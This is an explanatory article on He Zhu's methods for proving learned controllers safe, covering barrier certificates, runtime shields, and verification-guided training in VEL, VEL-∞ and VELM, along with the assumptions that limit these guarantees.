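# He Zhu's provable safety guarantees for learned controllers, and their limits

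## What He Zhu claims to guarantee

He Zhu is a computer scientist at Rutgers University who works on program synthesis, which generates programs from descriptions of what they should do, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as required. Since 2019, he and his co-authors have applied both to controllers. A controller, or policy, is a rule that converts measurements of a system, such as a car's speed and position, into an action, such as turning the steering wheel. Many controllers are now neural networks trained by trial and error, and nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in every situation. Zhu aims to prove that such a controller, or a simpler program running beside it, will keep a system out of the states its designers have listed as unsafe.

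### From program loops to controllers

Zhu worked on ordinary software before he worked on controllers. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists his 2016 doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *Learning Program Specifications from Sample Runs*, under *He Zhu 0001*. The title describes a method he has continued to use. He runs a program, guesses from the runs a property that always holds, then has a prover check the guess. For programs with loops, the property to look for is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass, however many passes the loop makes. A controller also runs in a loop, measuring and acting repeatedly with no set final pass.

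By 2019 Zhu was at the company Galois, where he published his first paper on learned controllers with Stephen Magill of Galois and Zikang Xiong and Suresh Jagannathan of Purdue. Jagannathan was his doctoral adviser. Zhu lists courses at Rutgers on his home page from the autumn of that year.

Zhu's aims have since grown. *He Zhu's Research Statement* describes a future in which verification is "a continual process—not an afterthought" and is interleaved with learning, whereas engineers usually train a model without regard to whether anyone can verify it and check it only at the end. He envisions verified systems working in homes, factories and disaster zones. *CS Professors He Zhu, Kostas Bekris, and Abdeslam Boularias receive NSF Award*, from the Rutgers Department of Computer Science, announces a three-year, $900,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation for robot programs that people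 can read and certify as safe before deployment. Neither Zhu's research statement nor his home page discusses AI risk, alignment or governance, so his views have to be drawn from technical writing about controllers and robots.

### Why a good record does not settle safety

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) introduce their method in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* with a standard example in this work, the inverted pendulum, which is a rod that a motor must keep upright. The pendulum's state consists of its angle from vertical and its angular velocity. Every hundredth of a second, the controller reads both and sets the motor's push.

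Reinforcement learning produces such a controller by trial and error. It starts with a neural network with random weights and runs it in simulation. A formula called the reward scores each step, for example by giving a higher score the closer the rod is to upright. After a batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward, and it repeats this process until the score stops improving. In the 2019 experiments, training the pendulum network, which had two hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons, took about 16 minutes on a desktop computer.

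The algorithm optimises an average, so a controller can score well and still fail disastrously on rare occasions. Suppose a run without a fall earns 100 points and a run with a fall earns none. A controller that drops the rod once in a thousand runs then averages 99.9. In a later paper, *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (2023), Zhu and his student Yuning Wang warn that a learned controller "may fail occasionally but catastrophically".

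Testing can miss rare failures. Zhu and colleagues ran each trained network 1,000 times in simulation without protection. A network controlling a platoon of four cars, which must keep a safe distance from one another, failed in eight runs. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had roughly a 45% chance of seeing no failures. In seven of the fifteen systems, the network never failed in 1,000 runs, but a controller that fails on average once in a thousand runs has a better than one-in-three chance of achieving the same result. Each run also lasted only 5,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds. A device operating for a year at the same rate goes through about three billion steps, some of them from states that no test run visited.

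### The pendulum as a mathematical object

To prove something about every run, one first has to write down what can happen in a run. The dynamics do most of this. They are the equations that give the next state from the current state and the action, and in the 2019 paper they take the form

s′ = s + f(s, π(s)) × t

where s is the state, π the controller, f the rate of change and t the length of a time step. The mass and length of the rod enter through f. Controller and dynamics together make up the closed loop: the action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. Much earlier work on verifying neural networks examined the network by itself. Zhu and colleagues object that safety claims lose much of their use when they ignore the surroundings in which the network operates.

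The initial states are those from which a run may begin. For the pendulum, they are all states with an angle within 20° of vertical and an angular velocity of at most 20° per second in either direction. The unsafe states are those in which the angle reaches 90°, meaning the rod has fallen, or the angular velocity reaches 90° per second, which is too fast. A disturbance is a change that the dynamics do not predict, such as a gust of wind. It appears in the equations as a term d that is added to the rate of change and may take any value between fixed bounds. The dynamics, initial states, unsafe states and disturbance bounds together make up the environment model. The horizon is the number of steps that a guarantee covers, and it is infinite for a pendulum that must never fall.

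No computer can follow infinitely many runs for infinitely many steps. Zhu's way around this is the loop invariant again, in geometric form. An invariant region is a set of states that meets these requirements:

- It contains every initial state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- One step of the closed loop from any state in the region, under any permitted disturbance, ends in the region.

A prover can check the last requirement because it concerns only a single step. If every step that starts inside the region also ends inside it, a pendulum that starts there stays there for any number of steps. The region is usually much smaller than the set of states that are not unsafe. For example, a rod at 80° and swinging outward has not fallen yet, but it may be too late to stop it from falling, in which case a region that included that state would fail the one-step check.

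Another technique, reachability analysis, computes step by step a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach within a finite horizon. Zhu has used both invariance and reachability. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024), a paper from outside Zhu's group, describes them as the two properties that safety proofs commonly use.

### The guarantee and its conditions

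Each of Zhu's guarantees is that the real system will never enter the stated unsafe set within the horizon if it follows the environment model, starts in the stated initial set and meets only disturbances within the stated bounds. Where the dynamics are known, the guarantee covers every run that meets these conditions, with no allowed failure rate. Most work in the field offers weaker guarantees. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* reports that leading methods typically have only empirical evidence of safety, and that the proofs they rely on hold in the limit or under idealised assumptions. Zhu's proofs also rest on assumptions, and their value for an actual machine depends on how well the machine meets them.

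The guarantee depends most on the environment model. A proof for one pendulum does not cover a pendulum with a different mass. When Zhu and colleagues made the rod 0.3 kg heavier, they computed a new verified program, which took 581 seconds. Even when the mass is correct, the equations are approximations. The 2019 paper replaces some terms with polynomials and advances time in steps using Euler's method, which, according to its footnotes, can be a poor fit for highly nonlinear systems. The proof also does not cover what happens between steps. Wang and Zhu's 2023 method covers every moment between control steps.

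Each guarantee is also stated for a particular set of starting states. The 2019 pendulum may start up to 20° from vertical. The 2023 paper also has a pendulum with an infinite-horizon proof, but that one starts within 0.1 radians, or just under 6°. A start slightly outside the stated set may still be safe, because the invariant region may extend further, but confirming this requires checking the region itself.

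Disturbance bounds are harder to defend because they must be estimated. In one of the 2019 benchmarks, a car must stay in its lane on a winding road, and the road's curvature is treated as the disturbance. The proof doesn't cover bends sharper than the bound. Zhu and colleagues assume that fitting a normal distribution to data during operation gives tight, accurate bounds. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so any finite bound drawn from it excludes some rare, large disturbances, which are the ones a safety engineer is likely to worry about.

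The guarantee also assumes that the controller acts on the true state and that the disturbance affects only the motion. It therefore doesn't cover a faulty angle sensor, unless someone widens the disturbance bounds to allow for the sensor's errors. Zhu treated corrupted measurements as a separate problem in a 2022 paper with Xiong, Joe Eappen and Jagannathan.

Even if all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the unsafe set that somebody wrote down, and the proof is no evidence that this set was the right one. The pendulum results depend heavily on this choice. With the limit at 90°, the network in the 2019 simulations never needed correction. With the limit at 30°, the unprotected network, trained for the looser limit, entered the unsafe region 41 times in 1,000 runs. At 23°, the paper reports 60 unsafe cases. Another benchmark models blood sugar in diabetic patients, and its safety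 property requires glucose to stay above a threshold. This rules out dangerously low blood sugar, but as the paper describes it, the property sets no upper limit, although high blood sugar also harms diabetic patients. In four of the fourteen specifications in the 2023 paper, the safety condition is "true", which means that no state counts as unsafe and the proof shows only that the system reaches its target.

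The guarantee is also one-sided. If the prover finds no invariant region, the controller may still be safe. A region may exist in a form the prover did not search, or the controller may be safe for reasons the method is too coarse to capture.

Within this common form, the claim has changed considerably since 2019. The proof in that year's paper covers only a short fallback program, which takes over when the neural network's action might leave the invariant region. In 2023, Wang and Zhu introduced VEL, which moves the proof into training so that it covers the controller that actually runs. Both methods need known dynamics. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) removes that requirement with VELM, which learns the equations from data. VELM's guarantee, however, is a probability that shrinks with each time step, and it doesn't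 cover the first round of exploration. *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* (Wang and Zhu, 2025) returns to known dynamics with VEL-∞, which extends the claim to endless tasks, such as driving back and forth between two points forever. The paper lists VEL-∞'s reliance on an explicit environment model among its main limitations.

### Language models as a source of drafts

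Language models have a small part in Zhu's plans. He proposes that a language model could suggest the skeleton of a robot program from a description of the task, though he expects such skeletons to be "potentially noisy or incomplete". Learning would then fill in the low-level movements, and verification would guide corrections until the program runs safely. He objects that current methods often give the language model a fixed set of concepts or a hard-coded library of skills, which limits what it can do on a new task. He also writes that language-model methods fail on a simulated house-cleaning task whose program needs complicated loops, though the example he cites is from 2023. He claims only preliminary evidence from his own work that combining language models with learning and verification is feasible.

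A block-stacking program in the same statement illustrates what verifying a draft would require. It was written by RoboScribe, a tool from Zhu's group that derives programs from demonstrations, rather than by a language model. The program repeatedly finds a block with nothing on top of it and places it on the tower. The loop invariant is that every block either is already in the tower or has nothing on top of it. From this a prover can show that every block is in the tower when the loop ends, however many blocks there are. But the argument assumes that the neural network moving the arm puts one block on top of the other each time. Zhu treats that as a separate proof about positions and velocities, which needs an environment model just as the pendulum does.

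## A verified fallback program beside the neural network

In their 2019 method, Zhu, Xiong, Magill and Jagannathan look for a much simpler controller that behaves roughly like the neural network, prove the simpler one safe, and run the two side by side. They prove nothing about the network itself, because they found existing neural network verifiers ineffective for a controller that runs indefinitely under complicated dynamics. The simpler controller only has to be safe, so it can be slow or clumsy. They conjecture that linear formulas are often enough for safety, and point to earlier experiments in which a robot under linear control could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently.

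### Copying the network with a linear formula

The user first supplies a sketch, which is a formula with the numbers left blank. For the pendulum it is

action = θ₁η + θ₂ω

where η is the angle, ω the angular velocity, and θ₁ and θ₂ the blanks. A random search fills them in, starting from zero. In each round the algorithm picks a random direction, shifts the two numbers slightly along it and slightly against it, and runs both versions in simulation. Each version scores higher the closer its actions are to those of the network in the same states, and it takes a large penalty for every unsafe state it enters. The algorithm then moves the numbers towards the better version and repeats. For the pendulum it arrived at −12.05η − 5.87ω, so a rod that leans right and is still falling right gets a strong push to the left.

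The states in this comparison come from the program's own runs. Because the program copies the network imperfectly, it drifts into states that the network would rarely visit, and it needs sensible actions there too.

The network performs better than the linear formula and can also help find it, though the evidence for this second use comes from a single system. On a pendulum whose motor push had to stay between −1 and 1, Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear formula by reinforcement learning without the network, and failed despite many attempts at tuning. With the network as a guide, they quickly found a linear formula that worked.

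### A polynomial that marks out the safe region

A close copy of the network may still be unsafe, so the next task is to find an invariant region for it. Zhu and colleagues describe the region with a barrier certificate, a polynomial E in the state variables. The region consists of all states where E is zero or negative. The user chooses the highest degree, which was 4 in the main experiments. With two state variables, that leaves 15 unknown coefficients. A solver looks for coefficients that satisfy these conditions:

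- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever one step of the closed loop leads from s to s′.

Every run starts with E at or below zero, and no step can raise E, so E never becomes positive. Since E is positive at every unsafe state, no run can reach an unsafe state, however long it lasts.

The condition on steps is stricter than necessary. A region is invariant if every step that starts inside it also ends inside it, even if E rises a little during the step. The stricter condition makes the search easier, because the average of two polynomials that satisfy all the conditions also satisfies them, and fast solvers exist for problems with this property. However, the solver may fail to find an invariant region even when one exists.

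The solver shows that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², which is never negative. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this technique covers a continuous range of states without sampling any of them.

### Covering every starting state

For four of the fifteen systems in the paper, one linear formula was not enough. The algorithm therefore builds a program with several branches. It picks an initial state that no certified region contains yet and searches for a formula and a certificate for a box of initial states around it. The box starts large enough to contain all the initial states. If the solver finds no certificate, the algorithm halves the box and tries again. Once the solver finds one, the algorithm stores the formula with its region and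 picks another uncovered initial state. It stops when a logic solver confirms that the stored regions together contain every initial state.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with position x and velocity y. The velocity changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + a, where a is the action. Runs start with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if either variable is outside the range −5 to 5.

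The algorithm happened to begin at (−0.46, −0.36). It found the formula P₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y with the certificate

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680.

At the starting point E₁ is about −665, well inside the region. But at (2.249, 2), which is also an initial state, E₁ is about +1129, so the proof for P₁ does not apply there. The algorithm took that state as its next starting point and found P₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y, with

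E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619.

Here E₂ is about −164, so P₂ applies. At the opposite corner, (−2.5, 2), E₂ is about +105 and E₁ is about −62, so P₁ applies instead. Covering all the initial states requires both formulas.

One step from (2.249, 2) illustrates the certificate. P₂ gives an action of about −2.70. After a time step of 0.01 seconds, the state is about (2.269, 1.825), where E₂ has fallen to about −181.

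The finished program uses P₁ wherever E₁ ≤ 0, uses P₂ wherever only E₂ ≤ 0, and aborts anywhere else. The paper's main theorem is that such a program is safe. A step under P₁ ends where E₁ ≤ 0 and a step under P₂ ends where E₂ ≤ 0, so the state never leaves the union of these two regions, which contains no unsafe states. The theorem applies only if the algorithm finishes, which Zhu and colleagues do not guarantee, because the boxes can keep shrinking forever. A state that triggers a new branch lacks a proof of safety but may still be safe.

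### The runtime check

The program now becomes a fallback for the network. At every step, the shield uses the environment model to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies in the certified region, the shield allows the action; otherwise, the program acts instead. Since the current state is inside the region, the program's action keeps the system there.

Suppose the Duffing oscillator is at (2.5, 2), a corner of the set of initial states, where E₂ is about −7. If the network outputs an action of +5, the predicted E₂ at the next state is about −15, so the shield allows the action. An action of +20 would raise E₂ to about +9, with E₁ also positive, so the shield substitutes the fallback's action of −2.48, and E₂ falls to about −26. There is no proof that +20 would have been safe, though it might have been harmless because the unsafe states are still some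 way off.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues had already placed a shield beside a learning system in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A designer writes safety rules in temporal logic, a language for statements about time, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The designer also supplies a coarse model of the surroundings with finitely many states. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the surroundings and finds every state from which the controller can obey the rules forever. The shield then blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

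Zhu and colleagues extended shielding to real-valued states and actions, so nobody has to divide the pendulum's angles and velocities into a finite number of cells and make sure that the division hides no danger. But their method needs explicit equations for the dynamics. It also handles a narrower kind of rule, a fixed set of states to avoid, and protects only a network that has finished training, whereas the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues also works during learning. Other researchers were also verifying backup controllers in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) cites several such methods and notes that they can scale further because the backup is often simpler than the learned controller.

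### Fifteen simulated systems

The fifteen simulated systems have 2 to 18 state variables, and the 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps add up to five million decisions for each. The algorithm found a fallback program for every system, in between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes, and the shield prevented every violation. In the seven systems where the network never failed, the shield never intervened. The other eight were:

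| System | State variables | Unsafe runs without shield | Branches in fallback | Interventions | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 2 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 2 | 60 | 3 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 1 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 1 | 64 | 8.7% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3.2% |
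| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 1 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

In the separate test with the pendulum's limit at 30°, the shield prevented all 41 of the network's violations. It intervened 414 times in five million decisions, or about once in 12,000.

In the 18-variable oscillator, the network often moved the system back and forth across the safety boundary, and the shield overrode nearly 2% of its decisions. Zhu and colleagues judge that 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe action and that the rest, roughly 24,000, were unnecessary. They suggest that the heavy penalty for unsafe states had made the fallback program too cautious. In the eight-car platoon, they found every intervention justified. The network there tended to take another unsafe action straight after a correction, so the fallback had to step in several times in a row.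 Wang and colleagues warn that when the main controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, a shield that switches between two controllers can make the motion erratic.

The results also show a benefit of keeping the network, since the shielded network settled all fifteen systems faster than the fallback program alone did. For the self-driving car, the shielded network took 146 steps on average and the program took 514. The median overhead of combining the two across the fifteen systems is 5.2%, which is higher than the "less than a few percent" stated in the paper's introduction.

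Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, try to reduce this overhead. They treat the 2019 method as the state of the art and compare it with their own, Aegis, on eight control systems. Aegis reduced time overhead by a factor of 2.2, memory use by 3.9 and interventions by 1.5. Its shield compares the network's action with that of a verified linear formula and overrides the network when the two differ by more than a threshold, so it doesn't need to evaluate a polynomial. But Shi and colleagues choose the threshold by an optimisation that penalises safety violations, and their rule never checks whether the next state lies in a certified region. Aegis also prevented every violation in its tests, but it lacks the step-by-step argument that makes the 2019 shield sound.

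### Where the equations can be wrong

The 2019 proof applies to an Euler approximation of the dynamics with steps of 0.01 seconds. Euler's method treats the rate of change as constant during each step, although it actually varies. In the Duffing step above, a more accurate calculation changes the computed next position and velocity by only about 0.001 each. It changes E₂ by less than 1, while E₂ falls by about 17 during the step, so the error is harmless there. But the proof also allows E to stay level during a step, which leaves no margin for any error.

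Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) show in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* that a proof about an approximate model can still guarantee that the real system stays as close as one likes to the certified region at each measurement, given a suitable certificate and a short enough time step. The theorem needs a certificate that pulls the state back once it has strayed slightly outside the region. The certificates from 2019 do not automatically qualify, because Zhu's condition only stops E from rising. The theorem also does not establish that 0.01 seconds is short enough for a particular machine. *Exact-Safe MPPI*, a 2026 paper on a different controller, has the reverse problem, because its proof is in continuous time and does not directly carry over to Euler steps. It reports that shorter steps reduced the errors, and that no run left the certified set with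 steps of 0.002 seconds.

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, note that a controller can also leave the safe set between measurements, even if it satisfies a discrete-time certificate at every measurement. They add a safety margin that grows with the length of the time step. For the pendulum the danger is small, because at less than 90° per second the rod turns by less than 1° in a hundredth of a second. Taylor and colleagues argue that at high sampling rates such excursions may not matter or may be too small to detect. A designer can probably deal with both time-step problems by leaving some room around the unsafe states, but the 2019 proof does not include a calculation of how much.

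Disturbances are a more serious problem. The normal distribution that Zhu and colleagues would fit to the data has no largest value, so someone has to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff at three standard deviations and an independent disturbance at every step, a controller that acts 100 times a second would meet a disturbance outside the bounds about every four seconds. At six standard deviations, this would happen about every two months, but such wide bounds make a certificate harder to find. Real disturbances such as gusts also tend to cluster and may not follow a normal distribution. A disturbance outside the bounds need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies once it happens, so with bounds chosen this way, the guarantee for the actual machine is at best a probability.

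Even disturbances within the bounds might get past the shield. The condition on steps accounts for them when the fallback program acts, but the shield must also check the network's action. The published algorithm does this by predicting the next state from the model. Disturbances make many next states possible, and the algorithm doesn't specify which of them to check. Suppose the shield checks only the one without any disturbance. In the Duffing example at (2.5, 2), a network action of +14 gives a predicted E₂ of about −0.4, so the shield allows it. If a gust then adds 1 to the acceleration, E₂ ends up at about +1.2. The state is now outside both certified regions, where the fallback program can only abort. Checking the worst case over all permitted disturbances would close this gap, but the shield would intervene more often.

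The simulations cannot reveal any of these problems, because they use the same dynamics as the proof. If a real pendulum's motor is weaker than the equations assume, the simulation contains the same error. The theorem already implies that the shielded runs will have no violations, so finding none mainly tests whether the software works. The runs are more informative about how often the networks fail and how much the shield interferes.

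### New environments need new shields

In the experiments for their 2019 paper, Zhu and colleagues took networks trained in one environment and ran them in four altered ones, each time writing down the change and computing a new shield for it. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, where they promise safety even in "unanticipated or previously unobserved environments".

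With 0.3 kg added to the pendulum, the network alone failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. The new shield, which took 581 seconds to compute, prevented the failures with 8,748 interventions. Lengthening the rod by 0.15 metres gave similar results. A longer pole on the cart caused only three failures, and the shield intervened eight times. The largest change, an obstacle in the self-driving car's path, raised the number of failures to 203. The shield for this case took 392 seconds to compute and intervened 108,320 times, or about 108 times per run.

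The people who built the shields knew exactly how these environments differed from the ones the networks were trained in. The experiments show that a new shield is quicker to produce than a new network, since networks of this size took at least 1,500 seconds to train. An engineer who knows that the pendulum has become heavier can protect the old network within ten minutes. If nobody notices the extra weight, the old shield keeps predicting the motion of the lighter pendulum. The paper mentions that existing algorithms could infer unknown dynamics from experiments, but it does not test a shield built that way.

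## Proving controllers safe during training

Wang and Zhu's VEL replaces the shielded neural network of 2019 with a programmatic controller, a short program of conditions and linear formulas. VEL verifies this program directly and, when a proof fails, uses the failure to train the program further.

Their main example is the Van der Pol oscillator, which has state variables x₁ and x₂ and an action u. The first variable changes at the rate x₂ and the second at the rate (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁ + u. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds. Runs start with x₁ between −0.51 and −0.49 and x₂ between 0.49 and 0.51. After 120 steps, or six seconds, both variables must lie between −0.05 and 0.05. On the way, the system must avoid an obstacle, the rectangle with x₁ between −0.3 and −0.25 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.35. Reinforcement learning produced this program:

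if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0
then u = 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35
else u = 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71

The "else" formula steers the system clear of the obstacle, and the "then" formula takes over to bring it to the target.

The learning algorithm needs a program whose output changes smoothly, so Wang and Zhu replace the sharp switch with a blend. The weight of the "then" formula rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the left side of the condition goes from negative to positive. The smoothed program behaves almost identically to the printed one far from the switching line, but the two can differ a lot close to it. At (−0.2, 0.4), the printed program outputs −4.43 and the smoothed one −1.92. The proof covers only the smoothed program, so it would not apply if an engineer implemented the if-then-else literally.

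### Computing every state the system can reach

VEL checks the program by reachability analysis, using an existing tool called Flow*. The analysis starts from the whole box of initial states. At each control step, it computes a set containing every action the program could choose from the current set of states. It then applies the equations for 0.05 seconds under all of those actions to get a set containing every state the system could pass through in that time. The states possible at the end of the step become the starting set for the next. If none of the 120 sets touches the obstacle and the last one lies inside the target, the program is correct for every run. Because each set covers the full 0.05 seconds, the proof includes the moments between control steps.

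The true sets soon take on complicated shapes. Flow* encloses each one in a slightly larger set, which it stores as a polynomial with a margin of error. This over-approximation keeps the proof sound because it includes every reachable state. But the excess becomes part of the next step's starting set, where it grows and new excess is added. This is called the wrapping effect.

This can happen quickly. Suppose a system rotates its states by 45° at every step, and a verifier can store only upright squares. If the states start in an upright square with sides of 1, the verifier needs a square with sides of 1.41 to enclose them after one step, 2 after two steps and 32 after ten, although the true set is still a square with sides of 1. The sets in Flow* fit much more tightly than upright squares, but their errors also accumulate.

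A good controller can therefore fail verification. The oscillator program reached its target in extensive simulations, but the computed sets kept expanding, so the analysis could not prove that every run reaches the target.

### Training on the failed proof

Wang and Zhu train the program on the computed sets of states, rather than finding a run that breaks the rules and training the program to avoid it. They argue that the latter may not work. The offending states may come only from over-approximation, in which case no such run exists, or they may occur between control steps, where reinforcement learning takes no samples.

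VEL encloses each set in a box and measures how badly the box violates the requirements. For the requirement x₁ ≤ 0.05, the loss is the largest amount by which x₁ exceeds 0.05 anywhere in the box, or zero if it never does. When several requirements must all hold, VEL takes the largest of their losses, and when any one of them is enough, it takes the smallest. For example, a box avoids the rectangular obstacle if it lies entirely to the left, to the right, above or below, so VEL takes the smallest of those four losses. The loss of the whole program is the worst violation over all the boxes, and a loss of zero proves that the program meets the requirements.

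Suppose the final box reaches x₁ = 0.09. The target ends at 0.05, so the loss is 0.04, provided no other violation is larger. VEL then looks for changes to the program that would reduce the loss. Flow* cannot supply derivatives, so VEL estimates them by randomly perturbing the program, as the 2019 method did when it copied a network. But VEL must repeat the entire reachability analysis to score each perturbed program.

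For simplicity, suppose that only the coefficient 6.79 changes, that raising it by 0.1 moves the edge of the final box in to 0.08, for a loss of 0.03, and that lowering it by 0.1 moves the edge out to 0.10, for a loss of 0.05. The estimated slope is (0.03 − 0.05) / 0.1 = −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, VEL raises the coefficient by 0.1 to 6.89. In practice, VEL averages the estimates from several random directions, updates all the numbers together and repeats until the loss is zero.

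The loss doesn't distinguish real violations from spurious ones. An update can therefore reduce it either by changing the system's actual runs or by making the program easier to analyse, for instance by drawing neighbouring runs closer together so that the boxes stay small. These updates don't use the reward, so the loop could produce a program that is proven safe but performs somewhat worse.

Wang and Zhu acknowledge that the loop may also settle at a positive loss and never reach zero, because the underlying verification problem is undecidable in general. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) prove that their repair procedure for a different kind of controller always stops, though it may stop without an answer.

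### Fourteen verified programs

VEL produced a verified program for all 14 benchmark tasks. Seven of the initial programs passed verification. The other seven had done well in tests but failed because of approximation errors, and they passed after going through the loop. This took between 2 seconds and a little over 3 minutes per task. This speed depends on the programs being simple. On the oscillator, two leading verifiers for neural networks each needed more than 100 seconds to analyse one small network once, and every update in VEL requires at least two analyses.

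The proofs cover small sets of initial states. The unicycle car's four state variables start between 9.5 and 9.55, between −4.5 and −4.45, between 2.1 and 2.11, and between 1.5 and 1.51. In the cruise control task, one variable may start anywhere from 90 to 110, but two others each have a range of only 0.05. A larger initial set makes every later set larger and allows larger approximation errors. The 2023 equations also have no disturbance term, so these proofs assume the model is exact.

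According to Wang and Zhu, building verification into training "eliminates the need for shielding". This is true within the environment model, because a verified program has no unsafe actions for a shield to block. But VEL uses a program instead of a neural network, so it may lose the speed advantage that the network had over the fallback program in 2019. The loss in performance may be small, since Wang and Zhu cite earlier results in which programmatic controllers earned rewards at least as high as those of neural networks.

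### Tasks that never end

Three of the 14 guarantees have no time limit, even though Flow* computes only finitely many steps. For the pendulum, the proof shows that every run starting in a certain box of states returns to that box by the end of the horizon without falling. The same proof then applies to the next horizon, and so on indefinitely. The pendulum may leave the box temporarily, whereas it could never leave an invariant region.

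VEL-∞ extends this argument to tasks with several stages. In one such task, a car in a valley must drive back and forth between two hilltops forever. The user writes this as "repeat (achieve RightTop; achieve LeftTop)", and can add "ensure" for conditions that must hold throughout and "or" for a choice of routes. VEL-∞ turns the description into a graph whose nodes are regions of states. Each edge is a subtask that starts anywhere in one region and must end in another within a limited number of steps.

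For each subtask, VEL-∞ first trains a neural network by reinforcement learning and estimates from test runs how many steps it needs. It then copies the network into a time-varying linear controller, which has a separate linear formula for each step. The copying minimises the difference between the two controllers' actions plus a penalty equal to VEL's loss times a weight. The weight rises as long as the loss is above zero. Once Flow* has verified the linear controller, the network is no longer needed.

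The endless cycle is safe because each subtask ends inside the set of states from which the next one has been proved to work. Suppose the outward trip works from anywhere within 2 metres of A and always ends within 3 metres of B. The return trip must then work from anywhere within 3 metres of B. If it always ends within 1 metre of A, the car can safely start the outward trip again, and the cycle can continue forever. If the return trip could end 2.5 metres from A, the second lap might begin in a state that no proof covers, even though each trip had looked successful. The regions in VEL-∞ limit speed as well as position, because a car that arrives at the right place too fast may overshoot.

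After verifying a subtask, VEL-∞ shrinks the target region to the states that Flow* found reachable, so the next subtask has fewer starting states. A search based on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm then picks the cycle with the fewest steps. In a test with nine connected rooms, the neural network for the subtask that closes the cycle steered into a wall, but the linear controller copied from it passed verification and completed the cycle.

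Wang and Zhu list the assumptions behind the proof:

- The dynamics are known and consist of polynomial and trigonometric terms combined by ordinary arithmetic.
- The dynamics and the controller are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state changes the result by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. This excludes sudden events such as a robot's foot striking the floor.
- Disturbances stay within fixed bounds.

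The method accounts for disturbances, which VEL does not. But unlike VEL's proof, its proof covers only the states at control steps, because its model moves directly from one step to the next. As with VEL, training may fail to produce a verifiable controller for some subtask.

The experiments cover eight tasks in six simulated environments. The simplest involve a point moving through rooms in two dimensions. The largest system, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, has six state variables and must either hover or fly endlessly between three positions. VEL-∞ found a verified controller for all eight tasks. It also learned from fewer simulated steps than five reinforcement learning methods without such proofs on every task except one, which was to reach a region and stay there. This comparison doesn't include the time Flow* takes. Wang and Zhu also had the quadrotor fly circuits of three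 to six legs, and the number of training steps grew in proportion to the number of legs.

### When the equations are unknown

In his research statement, Zhu names VEL's reliance on a known environment model as a potential limitation, because such a model is "often difficult to obtain accurately". VELM learns the model from data. It also addresses the danger of learning by trial and error on real hardware, where a robot can break something long before it has a good controller.

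VELM alternates between acting and learning. In the first round, a neural network with random weights acts without protection, and VELM records each state, action and next state. It then fits formulas to these records by symbolic regression, which searches expressions made of variables, constants, arithmetic, sines and cosines for those that best predict the next state. For a cart balancing a pole, it found that the cart's position increases by 0.02 times its speed at each step, which is correct because each step lasts 0.02 seconds. Its formula for the pole's rotation is more complicated but includes the term 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58), where θ is the pole's angle. This nearly equals 0.3 sin θ, the effect of gravity on a tilted pole.

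The formulas are never exact, so VELM adds an error band ±ε wide enough to cover every deviation in the data so far. It trains the neural network on this learned model, then copies the network into a time-varying linear controller, a method VEL-∞ later adopted. Flow* computes the set of states the linear controller can reach at each step, allowing for every error within the band. If all of these sets are safe, together they form the region where the network may explore.

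During the next round, a shield checks each of the network's actions. It allows an action if the whole band of predicted next states fits inside one of the verified sets for the steps up to that point. Otherwise the linear controller acts. Checking the whole band closes the gap that disturbances left in the 2019 shield. In a cruise control test, the shield sometimes had to brake well before a crash was close, because waiting would have made the crash unavoidable. VELM then adds the new data to its records, refits the formulas if any observation fell outside the band, and begins another round.

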